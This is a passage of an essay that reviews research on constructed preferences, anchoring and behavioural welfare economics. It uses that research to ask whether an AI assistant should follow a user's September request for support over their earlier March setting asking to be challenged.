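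One of these is scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as the answer. If the answer has to be in dollars, people can use a dollar payoff directly, but they have to translate a probability, which takes effort and can introduce errors. Thinking about the answer also draws attention to features that resemble it. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent, so matching units seem to explain a good part of the effect, though not all of it.

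The same explanation predicts reversals in choices that don't involve gambling. Participants in the study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman considered two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74 percent took the earlier payment. When asked how much immediate cash each payment was worth to them, they priced the later one higher 75 percent of the time.

A different effect appears when one feature matters more than the others. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choice with matching, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. In one problem, people considered two road safety programmes. The first would save more lives, but it cost $55 million and more money per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 percent picked the first programme.

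Other groups did a matching task, in which they saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. If someone filled in $40 million as the cost of the programme that saved more lives, they should prefer the other, cheaper programme when the cost is $55 million, as it was in the original problem. By this reasoning, only 4 percent of the people who did the matching task favoured the programme that saved more lives. Different people did the two tasks, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a gap of 63 percentage points is far too large to come from chance differences between the groups.

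Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect, in which the most important feature counts for more in a choice than in matching. A person choosing can take whichever option is better on that feature, while matching requires them to decide how much of one feature is worth how much of another. Going by the most important feature is easier. It's also easier to defend, because saving more lives is a good reason for a choice and people are uncomfortable saying that the extra lives cost too much.

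People may therefore form a preference partly by looking for a good reason. In a study Slovic describes, Irwin and colleagues asked people about an improvement in air quality and an upgrade to a computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air as more valuable but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41 percent of them reversed their preference. There are nobler reasons to choose clean air, while a computer brings a price to mind. But the reasons people give are a poor guide to why they made a choice, since people in experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness have explained choices they never made.

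A settings form that offers "challenge my arguments, do not reassure me" also asks for a choice. Most people would find it easier to justify wanting the truth than wanting comfort, and someone setting up an assistant has no argument in progress to remind them how unpleasant being challenged can be. If the air quality result carries over, the form would have made people more likely to choose challenge, even those who would give up a lot of it for some encouragement in the middle of a conversation. Nobody has run that experiment, so this is only a guess about the March answer.

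Researchers agree much more about the effects than about the theory. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people judge gambles either by rating their attractiveness or by naming a buying price. The two methods produced different rankings, but the data didn't fit the theory that the method of asking only shifts how much weight each feature gets. They proposed that the method changes the process people use to reach a judgement. They also varied which other gambles people saw, which changed the numbers people gave but had very little effect on the rankings.

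### Coherent arbitrariness

People's answers can also look orderly while depending on something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device determined which answers would count, and the purchases were real.

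Students whose digits were in the top fifth were willing to pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. The digits had no bearing on what a keyboard was worth, but they influenced how much students would pay for every product. Yet more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which products they valued more, but not how much money each was worth to them.

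Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant noise, to rule out the possibility that the students had been unsure how much use they would get from a keyboard. Participants heard a high-pitched scream over headphones before they put a price on it. The experimenters asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents, then had everyone name the payment they would need for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of it. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups raised their prices in sensible proportion to the length of the noise. The gap between them did not narrow over nine rounds of naming prices and hearing the noise whenever they sold.

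Another version used longer noises and took the starting numbers from people's social security numbers. People also ranked the noise against ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or discovering that the milk had gone off. The starting number changed the payment they asked for but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise.

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people come to the question with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might think an ordinary wine is worth between $5 and $30 and a rare one between $10 and $50. They'll refuse the ordinary bottle at $40 and accept it at $3. At $25 the range doesn't determine their answer, but they still have to give one. If they say yes, the rare bottle must be worth more than $25 too, and every later answer has to be consistent with the first. Ariely and colleagues call this imprinting.

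They tested it with three different unpleasant sounds. Some participants considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and others considered them in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three amounts. The people who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63, so the first amount still influenced them more than the latest one.

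Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran a similar procedure with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer. Ariely and colleagues had found correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 between the starting number and the price. In the first new experiment, which used selling prices, the correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.21 and only one was statistically significant. Neither a second experiment with buying prices nor one with lotteries found a significant correlation.

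Maniadis then repeated the noise experiment with List and Tufano, who had run the study with vinegar and Lucozade. They found an effect about half the original size, which could have been chance, and called it a failure to replicate. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, disagreed because nearly half the prices in the new study were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low starting number to pull them down. The data were also so imprecise that they were compatible with an effect larger than the original.

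More data have mostly supported a real but smaller effect. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran the buying task with 392 students, varying the source of the number, the setting and the cover story. Anchoring was strong, near the middle of earlier results, and none of these variations explained why studies disagree. The effect did depend on whether the starting numbers fell among prices people found plausible, which fits the idea of a range. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in economics*, pooled 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported and weaker when the number was random. Maniadis was an author of both failed replications, which makes the result more persuasive.

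A moderate effect doesn't support the strongest claims about these experiments. Even the highest correlation in the original study, 0.52, means the social security number accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in what students would pay. The rest may include differences in how much they wanted a keyboard. The results are good evidence that many people have no exact price in mind for such things, but much weaker evidence that they'd pay any price.

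### From varying answers to missing preferences

One could draw three conclusions from this. People might have preferences that some ways of asking measure badly. They might have preferences about some things and not others. Or they might have no preferences about anything until someone asks.

Lichtenstein and Slovic originally wrote as if the problem was bad measurement. In their casino report, they said the strain of combining different kinds of information leads people to use strategies that "do an injustice to" their underlying values. There is also a statistical case for this view. A player in Las Vegas could not price the safer bet above the 12 chips it might win, but could price the long shot anywhere up to 79. Random mistakes by people who valued the bets equally would therefore tend to give the long shot the higher price. Collins and James (2015) argue that the way people have to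 respond, combined with some randomness in how they choose, can account for reversals. If so, a reversal is compatible with a single underlying ranking.

But calling an answer a measurement error requires some idea of the correct answer. When two scales give different weights for the same object, you can try other scales, and nearly all of them will match one or the other. With preferences, trying another method tends to add to the disagreement, because prices, ratings and choices can each rank the same gambles differently. The road safety study gives no reason to treat either 67 percent or 4 percent as the better measurement. Calling one answer an error is convincing when people see both of their answers and give one up, as many did with Kahneman's theatre tickets, but much less convincing when they still feel drawn to both.

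At the other extreme, Grether and Plott wrote that the inconsistency suggests "no optimization principles of any sort" behind even the simplest choices. They were describing the seriousness of the threat to economics, which they then tried to get rid of. Read as a general claim that people have no preferences, the statement undermines its own evidence. A player who chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher is inconsistent only because they prefer more chips to fewer. Without that settled preference, we couldn't infer from the two prices which bet the player thought was better. The experiments also found many stable rankings, such as the keyboard over the trackball.

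Some of the same researchers have nevertheless looked beyond prices. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* challenges the idea that people can always tell whether a familiar experience is pleasant. Its title refers to the boy who persuades his friends that painting a fence is a treat. This matters for the September user, who has to decide whether six months of objections from a machine have been stimulating or tiresome. But even if people are unsure about some experiences, it doesn't follow that they have no preferences about any.

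The remaining possibility, that people have preferences in some matters and not in others, fits the evidence best. Slovic defends this view, confining construction to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people may have only a partial ordering because they have many goals that can't be measured against each other. There may be a fact about whether the same student prefers the keyboard to the trackball, but no fact about whether the student prefers the keyboard to $30.

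The experiments don't show how common such gaps are, because they used choices where reversals were likely. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed pairs of bets with equal average winnings to catch people reversing, and nobody would expect reversals between a good bet and one that is worse in every respect. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has criticised the research on similar grounds, arguing that it overlooks the lasting preferences people do have.

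Some users may have no settled preference between being challenged and being supported. But someone who has spent years in a debating society, or who can't bear criticism from anyone, may have a preference that no form or chat would change. An assistant that has only the two instructions can't tell which sort of user it has.

### The March form was also a question

Designers who read about constructed preferences may be tempted to use the research to discount a user's later request. They might argue that the September message was a product of the moment because it came after a bruising exchange, and that the profile shows what the user really wants. PersonaMem-v3 takes a similar approach when it counts an isolated contradiction as noise.

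But the March form was also a way of asking the question. Its designer chose and worded the two options, and the user saw them before the assistant had challenged any arguments. A clean settings page can produce a preference for challenge, just as a bad evening can produce a preference for support. Anyone who dismisses the request because the occasion shaped it has to dismiss the profile for the same reason.

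Which answer the system treats as the user's profile, and which as a contradiction of it, depends only on which came first. Suppose the user had started with the chat, without filling in a form, and asked the assistant to be supportive from then on. The assistant would have stored that request as the profile. If the user had later ticked "challenge my arguments" on the settings page, the system would have treated the tick as the contradiction.

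By September the user had experience of being challenged, and they wrote the request in their own words, without a list to choose from. When they filled in the form, they could consider the question while nothing was upsetting them. These differences may be reasons to trust one answer more as a guide to what will go well for the user, but they don't show that either answer reflects a ranking the user already had.

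If imprinting made the March answer shape the later ones, the user's acceptance of being challenged all summer adds little independent support for that answer, though a designer might cite it as confirmation. But an answer that shapes later ones has begun to look like a preference, so the September message could be a genuine update even if the original ranking was arbitrary. The experiments on imprinting lasted about 25 minutes, so they don't show whether a tick on a form still influences anyone six months later.

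Asking the user again doesn't solve the problem, because the new question can also shape the answer. "Do you still want me to be honest with you?" and "Would you like me to be more encouraging?" would probably get different answers from the same person on the same day. Slovic discusses a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about informed consent in medicine. If patients form their preferences while doctors explain the options, the doctors are helping to create the preferences they are supposed to respect. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, and he offered no simple rules for it. An assistant that asks a follow-up question is in much the same position, and it should at least mention both options and the drawbacks of each for the user.

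If a user has no settled ranking, then on this view the question "has the preference really changed?" has no answer. The assistant shouldn't estimate the probability that it has, and certainly shouldn't tell the user that deep down they still want to be challenged. The view doesn't determine which instruction to follow, but it removes the usual excuse for overruling the September message, which is that the user really prefers something else. Since there is no hidden preference to protect, the assistant may as well do what the user is now asking.

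This view also removes the usual reason for discarding the March answer. HabitusMem would mark that record "superseded". Someone who thinks the user built both answers would keep both, each with its date and how the question came up. If the user opens the settings page again in December and ticks "challenge my arguments", the assistant should go back to challenging the user's arguments, without concluding that the September answer was a mistake.

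## The view that stable dispositions lie beneath constructed answers

Someone can accept that the user made up both answers on the spot and still think the answers drew on a lasting disposition. A person who cares a lot about being right brings that concern to a settings form, a chat and an argument at dinner, even if they have never had to rank two ways a machine could treat them. This is the reason to reject premise 2 of the argument against a true update, which requires a ranking that existed before the form appeared.

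### The pillow debate

In 2008 Itamar Simonson, who had spent years showing how context changes people's choices, published a defence of lasting preferences. One of his examples was a pillow he liked at once, even though he had already been satisfied with the way he slept. He saw this as a sign of an inherent preference, which is long-lasting, exists before anything tests it, and can lie dormant until the person encounters the right object.

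Simonson based much of his case on doubts about the experiments on construction. People find it hard to judge what a feature is worth in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparison is available, and an experiment that supplies one will tend to find a strong effect of context. Most studies also measure preferences only at the moment of choice, and seldom test whether an effect lasts or what people prefer after using what they chose. Simonson expected inherent preferences to matter most when people experience an object directly, which would favour the September answer.

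Simonson criticized, among others, Bettman, Luce and Payne, who had called consumer choice "inherently constructive" in *Constructive consumer choice processes* (1998). They argued that people often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information, but they also wrote that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects. In their reply to Simonson, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), they argued that theories of construction had never ruled out stability. They found his notion of an "inherent" preference unclear and thought researchers would learn more by studying the conditions under which preferences become stable.

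They also pointed out that context can influence an experience as well as a prediction of it. This weakens the case for trusting the September answer on the grounds that it came from experience. Being challenged may have felt worse to this user because they expected a machine to be agreeable, or because they mostly used the assistant late at night. Six months of use would teach them what being challenged is like in those conditions, but it may feel different in others.

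Both sides therefore accept that some preferences last, and disagree mainly about why. A steady answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift point out in *The Synthesis of Preference* that a preference can look stable because a person keeps constructing it in the same context. For example, a user who only opens the settings page on quiet Monday mornings might tick "challenge my arguments" every time only because the context is the same.

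They admit that the pillow example is no better as evidence. Simonson may have been attracted by something in the shop that he didn't notice, and in general it is hard to prove that a disposition, rather than such a cue, produced a particular choice. They ask critics not to hold a new idea to the standards of an established one. That is reasonable for a research programme, but it doesn't help a designer who has to decide what a user wants.

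### From broad qualities to particular rankings

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift try to combine what is right in both views. They suggest that people have dispositions toward "meta-attributes", broad qualities such as comfort, speed or pleasure. Simonson had mentioned the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a remote that responds to the player's movements. People who had never encountered the remote could hardly have preferred it, but they could have had a disposition toward lifelike games, which became a preference for the remote when they tried it. Similarly, a child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition toward sweet foods, and prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both.

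On this account, a person's disposition is stable, but they construct a preference when they apply it to a choice between particular things. Someone who wants a fast computer may have no opinion about processor speed or core count until they compare two machines, and the machines on offer can affect which of these they decide to care about. The assistant's user may likewise want their work to be good and dislike feeling stupid. The form in March may have led them to translate those concerns into a request for challenge, and the chat in September into a request for support. Alternatively, one of the concerns may have grown stronger over the summer.

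Whether the child preferred chocolate before tasting it depends on what counts as a preference. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift note that in the dictionary sense, preferring one thing to another means at least acting in accordance with the preference, so they speak of dispositions that underlie preferences. A functionalist can count the disposition itself as a preference, since it explains what the child goes on to choose. If the functionalist is right to use the word this broadly, premise 2 is false. The broader use suits designers, who mostly want to know how the user will react in the future and care less about how the user consciously ranked the options in the past.

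A bigger problem is that many dispositions toward broad qualities are only preferences for more of each quality. Wanting more speed and more battery life doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other. The same is true of wanting both challenge and support. So the view needs dispositions with relative strengths as well as directions.

### A formula with two parts

Research on consumer choice offers a simple way to represent those strengths. In the standard theory, each option has a fixed value to a person, who picks the option with the highest value. But adding a third option can change how two others compare, and can even increase the share of people who choose one of them. Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a model in which the value of an option is the sum of two components. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift write it as

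$$V(x,S) = v(x) + \theta\, g(x,S)$$

Here $x$ is an option and $S$ is the set of options on offer. The first term, $v(x)$, is what the option is worth to the person regardless of the other options. The second, $g(x,S)$, is what the context adds to or subtracts from that value, and $\theta$ is the weight given to the context. The person chooses the option with the highest total, $V$. If $\theta$ is zero, the formula reduces to the standard theory. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift expect $\theta$ to vary with the person, the kind of product and the setting.

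The formula doesn't quite fit a chat. In a 1992 article, Simonson and Tversky use "context" to mean the set of options, but they note that other researchers use it to mean the whole choice environment. Nobody gave the September user a list of options, so the bruising conversation is a context only in the wider sense. It may also be wrong to assume that $\theta$ is large. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less*, researchers have failed to replicate some context effects, including the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes people more likely to choose the better version.

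Suppose that $\theta$ in the formula is 1, and that in March challenge was worth 6 to the user and support 5, with no effect from the context. By September, either the context adds 2 to support or $v(\text{support})$ has risen to 7.

| | Value of challenge | Value of support | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 5 | Challenge |
| September, if the context adds 2 to support | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Support |
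| September, if $v(\text{support})$ has risen to 7 | 6 | 7 | Support |
| Later, once the context effect has passed | 6 | 5 | Challenge |
| Later, after the rise in $v(\text{support})$ | 6 | 7 | Support |

The user writes the same message in both cases, and the difference appears only when the context passes. On this view, a genuine update is a change in $v$, because $v$ represents what the user carries from one occasion to the next. In the other case, the user's lasting ranking has not changed since March, even though they sincerely wanted support when they wrote the message.

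A change in the user's disposition, $v$, can also be too small to reverse the ranking. If $v(\text{support})$ had risen from 5 to 5.8 and the chat had added another 1, the user would have asked for support but gone back to wanting challenge afterwards. The weight on context, $\theta$, matters too. If $v$ stays the same and the chat adds 2 before weighting, the total for support is $5 + 2\theta$, which exceeds 6 only if $\theta$ is more than one half, so a user less affected by moods and settings would never have sent the message.

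Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift expect $v$ to change slowly, through learning, experience or satiation, while contexts add quick, local changes. They compare this to the weather, which follows the season but on any given day also depends on local winds. They suggest a model in which a customer seldom moves between hidden preference states, but the context can make a choice deviate from the current state. The model resembles the equation in HabitusMem, but it explicitly includes the effect of context on the answer.

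The two terms can also influence each other. A context effect may change how the lasting preference develops, so one especially harsh conversation in September could leave the user less fond of argument in October. The request would then have started as a context effect and become an update.

### Which context is neutral?

The formula makes the difference between an update and a context effect look precise, but nobody observes $v$ and $g$ separately. A person's choices depend only on the total. For any amount $c(x)$, one can add it to the first term and take it off the second without changing anything the person does:

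$$v(x) + \theta\, g(x,S) = \big[v(x) + c(x)\big] + \theta\left[g(x,S) - \frac{c(x)}{\theta}\right]$$

To determine $v$, one has to decide in which context $g$ is zero. The totals in the example were 6 and 5 in March and 6 and 7 in September, and at least three accounts fit them equally well.

| Neutral context | $v$ of challenge and support in March | $v$ of challenge and support in September | Effect of context on support |
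|---|---|---|---|
| The form only | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 | +2 in September |
| The chat only | 6 and 7 | 6 and 7 | −2 in March |
| Both | 6 and 5 | 6 and 7 | None |

Only the last account includes a genuine update. If the form was neutral, the user preferred challenge all along and had a bad evening. If the chat was neutral, the user preferred support all along, but the form made support seem less attractive, perhaps by making it sound like a weakness.

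Repeating the question in the same context would help show whether $v$ has changed. Suppose the user opens the same form in December and ticks support. If the form influences people in the same way each time, $v$ must have changed in favour of support. But the December answer wouldn't show that $v$ favoured challenge in March, so it wouldn't prove that the user's lasting ranking had reversed. And after nine months with the assistant, the user may read the form differently.

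The calmer setting is also a context, so it isn't neutral. The first component of Tversky and Simonson's model also depends on context, since it reflects the background of options a person has met before. By September, that background would include the objections from the whole summer.

Removing the effect of context can also remove something the user has learned. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004), in *Extending Compromise Effect Models*, discuss this possibility for the compromise effect, in which people favour an option when it falls between two extremes. Shoppers may be unsure how much of a feature they want but fairly sure how their tastes compare with other people's. If they think of themselves as average, the middle of the range is a sensible guess. The September chat may have been similarly informative, for example if the assistant's last twenty objections had all turned out to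 be trivial.

None of this shows that $v$ doesn't exist. But Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift themselves call such models "paramorphic", meaning they can fit people's choices without describing the mental process behind them. So a good fit isn't evidence that the user has a stored number for support, or even a disposition of definite strength.

### Preference purification

Economists have the same difficulty when they measure whether a policy makes people better off. They have traditionally assumed that people are better off when they get what they prefer, which is hard to apply if preferences depend on context. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12. Owning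 a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but this doesn't make either figure correct.

Another of their examples is closer to the September message. Workers chose free snacks that they would receive a week later. Some chose soon after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungrier. The late-afternoon group picked more unhealthy snacks, even when the delivery time was the same. Their hunger that day influenced a choice about the following week. Similarly, a user who writes "from now on" can be thinking mostly about the present conversation, so those words don't rule out a context effect.

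Many economists have responded by trying to work out what people would have chosen if they hadn't made mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In the formula, this means finding $v$ and ignoring $g$. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue for "nudging" people toward better choices, imagine a person with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and what this idealised person would choose is supposed to show what that judgement is.

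Other economists have tried to recover underlying preferences with statistics. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. They propose fitting a model that includes the usual psychological biases, setting those biases to zero, and deciding by the corrected preferences. An assistant with a contradictory profile of its user is in a similar position, except that it can ask the user.

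Purification is convincing when there is an independent standard for judging the choice. If two energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, almost everyone would rather pay less, so a customer who picks the more expensive tariff because the bills are confusing has made a mistake. But there is no such standard for whether the user should want to be challenged or supported.

Infante and colleagues argue that in such cases, purification implicitly treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts their expression. This picture is open to the complaint Kahneman made about Plott, that it uses psychology only to explain the failures. Infante and colleagues think psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Dividing the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't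 provide a reason either, because the reflective system may have evolved to assist the older, automatic one and may be unable to make every decision alone.

They test the idea on Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and on SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits on attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what it would do to his health. But those facts settle the question only if there is also a correct way to weigh pleasure against health, and neither economists nor decision theorists have shown that there always is. If there isn't one in this case, SuperReasoner will still feel drawn to whichever food is displayed more prominently, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choice then depends on context even though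 he has made no mistake.

If rationality required a person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could pick a ranking arbitrarily, but there would be no reason to call that ranking Joe's. The same applies to an idealised version of the assistant's user. Even knowing everything about how criticism affects their work and mood, this person might ask for support after an upsetting conversation and for challenge on a quiet morning.

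Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what matters most to someone without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it seems fair to say that he really prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but he might equally regret the fruit if he were hungry in the cafeteria and had brought too little money for cake. Joe also thinks small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves.

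The objection is strong when a person regrets either choice, but weaker when they regret only one, as with someone who regrets the cake in every setting, including the cafeteria. If the September user had apologised to the assistant after every earlier outburst and never regretted being challenged, it would be reasonable to infer a lasting disposition toward challenge. Infante and colleagues show only that people need not have such a disposition, so some people may still have one.

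*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by separating procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). An economist can then ask which preferences would make Joe's attitudes coherent without assuming that some part of Joe already reasons perfectly. The article then discusses two further challenges to purification that arise on this account. Coherence alone wouldn't settle the September case, because the user could become consistent by giving up either instruction.

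Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest procedure they call regularisation. An economist studying unemployment may need one home address for each worker, and so assign one to people who have two, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. An assistant that can store only one instruction could likewise pick one of a user's conflicting answers. This would give it a usable profile, but no grounds for telling the user that the stored answer is what they truly want.

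### Keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics: an impossibility result* describes two ways for economists to get from what people choose to what is good for them. They can require a person's welfare ranking to be the same in every context, as advocates of preference purification do, or they can defer to the person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) take the second approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, where they define welfare in terms of choices and make no claims about what lies behind those choices.

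A choice situation, in their framework, consists of a set of options $X$ and an "ancillary condition" $d$. The ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that whoever is judging the person's welfare treats as irrelevant. Examples include the order of the options, the default, an arbitrary number shown beforehand, or the time at which the person chooses. $C(X,d)$ is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation $P^*$:

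$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every admissible } (X,d) \text{ with both } x \text{ and } y \text{ in } X$$

$x$ ranks above $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ in an admissible situation where $x$ is available, so a single contrary choice removes the ranking. These rankings never form a cycle, so a planner who follows them can't be used as a money pump the way some of the gamblers were.

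This approach has an advantage over purification because nobody has to say which context is neutral. Suppose support is worth 5, and the context can add anything from 0 to 2 to that value. If challenge is worth 8, the user picks it in every context, since support is never worth more than 7, and the relation ranks challenge higher. If challenge is worth 6, the user picks challenge in some contexts and support in others, and the relation doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as the effects of context shrink.

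The relation therefore doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow the March instruction or the September one. The user chose challenge over support on the form and support over challenge in the chat, so neither ranks above the other. The relation can still rule out other options. If the user would never ask the assistant to mock them when challenge or support was available, both rank above mockery.

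Bernheim and Rangel discuss a conflict of the same form, in which a person prefers one thing when choosing in advance and another when the moment arrives. Some people trust the earlier choice because it avoids temptation, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle which to trust. Asking the person which choice should count only adds another choice situation, which can remove rankings from the relation but never create them.

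The relation also treats a user whose disposition has changed the same as one who was briefly upset, because the time of choosing is an ancillary condition. The March choice still contradicts the September one, however many years pass. Bernheim and Rangel could avoid this by including changes in the person in the description of the options, as they do with hunger, which they regard as relevant to welfare. But then someone has to decide whether the user has changed, which was the original question.

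They do allow a choice situation to be deleted if the person misunderstood the options because of inattention, a lapse of memory or a bad forecast. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right. Stepping out does not show that these visitors want to be run over. On this definition, a mistake is a choice that someone makes when they misunderstand the options and contradicts when they understand them.

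Deletion could settle the September case either way. If the user had badly misjudged in March how being challenged would feel, the March form would be deleted and support would rank higher. If by September they had forgotten how often the objections had saved them from embarrassment, the September message would be deleted instead. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence of the misunderstanding, such as a test of what the person knew or their own admission that they overlooked something. Being upset isn't enough on its own, since an upset person can still understand what they are asking for.

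Infante and colleagues call $P^*$ "rather unhelpful" before any choices are deleted, and note that even afterwards it ranks only the options on which the remaining choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel can reply with their proof that any criterion that ranks more options than $P^*$ must sometimes overrule a choice. So anyone who claims to know that the user would be better off with challenge, or with support, is treating one of the user's instructions as a mistake, and should be able to say what the mistake was.

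Sugden prefers a criterion that favours giving people more opportunity to choose, without referring to their preferences. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers Sugden's critique of latent preferences powerful, but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives it if economists rethink why they measure welfare by people's choices. She concludes that the critique doesn't justify a proposal as radical as Sugden's. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers the criticisms and describes limitations of the alternative. In his response to commentators on his book, Sugden maintains that most behavioural economists who make recommendations still rely implicitly on an inner rational agent. That may be true of most of them, but it doesn't seem to apply to $P^*$, which anyone can calculate from choices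 without assuming anything about the mind.

### Following the request without rewriting the profile

An assistant that took dispositions seriously would start being supportive as soon as it received the September message, because the user then wants support more than challenge, whether the extra value comes from $v$ or from the context. It is uncertain whether the user will still want support in October, so the assistant should wait before replacing the March answer in the profile.

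The assistant should watch how the user reacts when circumstances change. If they still welcome encouragement when a project is going well and nobody has criticised them, their disposition has probably shifted, and the profile should change. If they start asking "what's wrong with this?" again as soon as the bad week is over, the request came mostly from the context. The assistant could then record that this user likes support after a hard conversation and challenge otherwise. The waiting period is a compromise, since the user did say "from now on", and an assistant that went back to arguing without asking would be letting a theory override a clear instruction.

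The assistant should also record the broad dispositions behind each request, where the user has revealed them. "Wants the work to be good" and "hates being made to feel stupid" may both be true in March and in September, even though the instructions given in those months conflict. An assistant that knew both could kindly point out the one flaw that would ruin a draft and leave out the nitpicking. The user might be happy with that in either month.

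Sometimes the context persists. If the user's job is hard every day, they will want support every evening for as long as they have the job. The assistant won't be able to tell whether this comes from a lasting disposition or from the repeated context, but it should behave the same way in either case until the user changes jobs.

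## The view that a request is a decision and needs no prior preference

If the message is evidence about the user, it makes sense to wait and see whether the September mood lasts. But people also use words like "from now on" to make a decision, and they can do that without describing a preference they already had.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. The two lists may end up identical. But if both include butter and the man bought margarine, the man made a mistake in his shopping and the detective made a mistake in his record.

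A profile meant to model the user resembles the detective's list. If a request is a decision, the March form was more like the shopper's list, because the user was telling the assistant what to do. In September, the user changed the instructions. On this view, a change of instruction is enough for a genuine update, so premise 1 of the argument, which requires two preferences, is false.

On two philosophers' accounts, deciding can also produce the preference. This is a reply to the possible objection that a new instruction isn't a new preference, and so the view changes the subject from preferences to decisions.

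### Making up one's mind

Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world politics and not about yourself. Richard Moran built a theory of self-knowledge on this observation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He argues that people can usually say what they believe because it is up to them to make up their minds in light of the reasons. The same goes for many of the things they want. A user who wonders whether they want an assistant to challenge them will think about how its objections affect their work and their evenings, and their conclusion is what they want.

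Moran contrasts this with learning about oneself from evidence. Someone in psychoanalysis may accept the analyst's argument that she feels betrayed, although she can't see that anyone betrayed her. She may be right about the feeling, but she knows about it much as she might know about someone else's. On Moran's account, a preference a person forms while answering can be fully their own, because they arrived at it by considering reasons they accept.

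Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised a difficulty for this method in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005). "Do I believe this?" can mean "do I already believe it?", and thinking it through may change the answer. In the same way, a user who deliberates in September may learn nothing about what they wanted in August. This is a difficulty for a theory of self-knowledge, but it doesn't matter here because the assistant only needs to know what the user has decided.

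Some wants also don't respond to reasons. Krista Lawlor, in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), discusses a woman who wonders whether she wants another child. Deciding that it would be a good idea doesn't tell her whether she wants one, and she has to notice what she feels and imagines. A user worn out by criticism may crave relief whatever they decide. But they can still decide how the assistant should behave, just as people on diets can decide what to buy while hungry.

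Moran says less about what happens when a person has considered all the reasons and they favour neither option. Ruth Chang has written about such choices for decades. She argues that two options can be "on a par", which means that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. To see why they aren't equal, suppose a user can't rank challenge ($C$) against support ($S$). Now improve challenge slightly by having the assistant drop its remarks about punctuation, and call this $C^+$. Equality would imply

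$$C = S \ \text{ and } \ C^+ > C \ \Rightarrow\ C^+ > S$$

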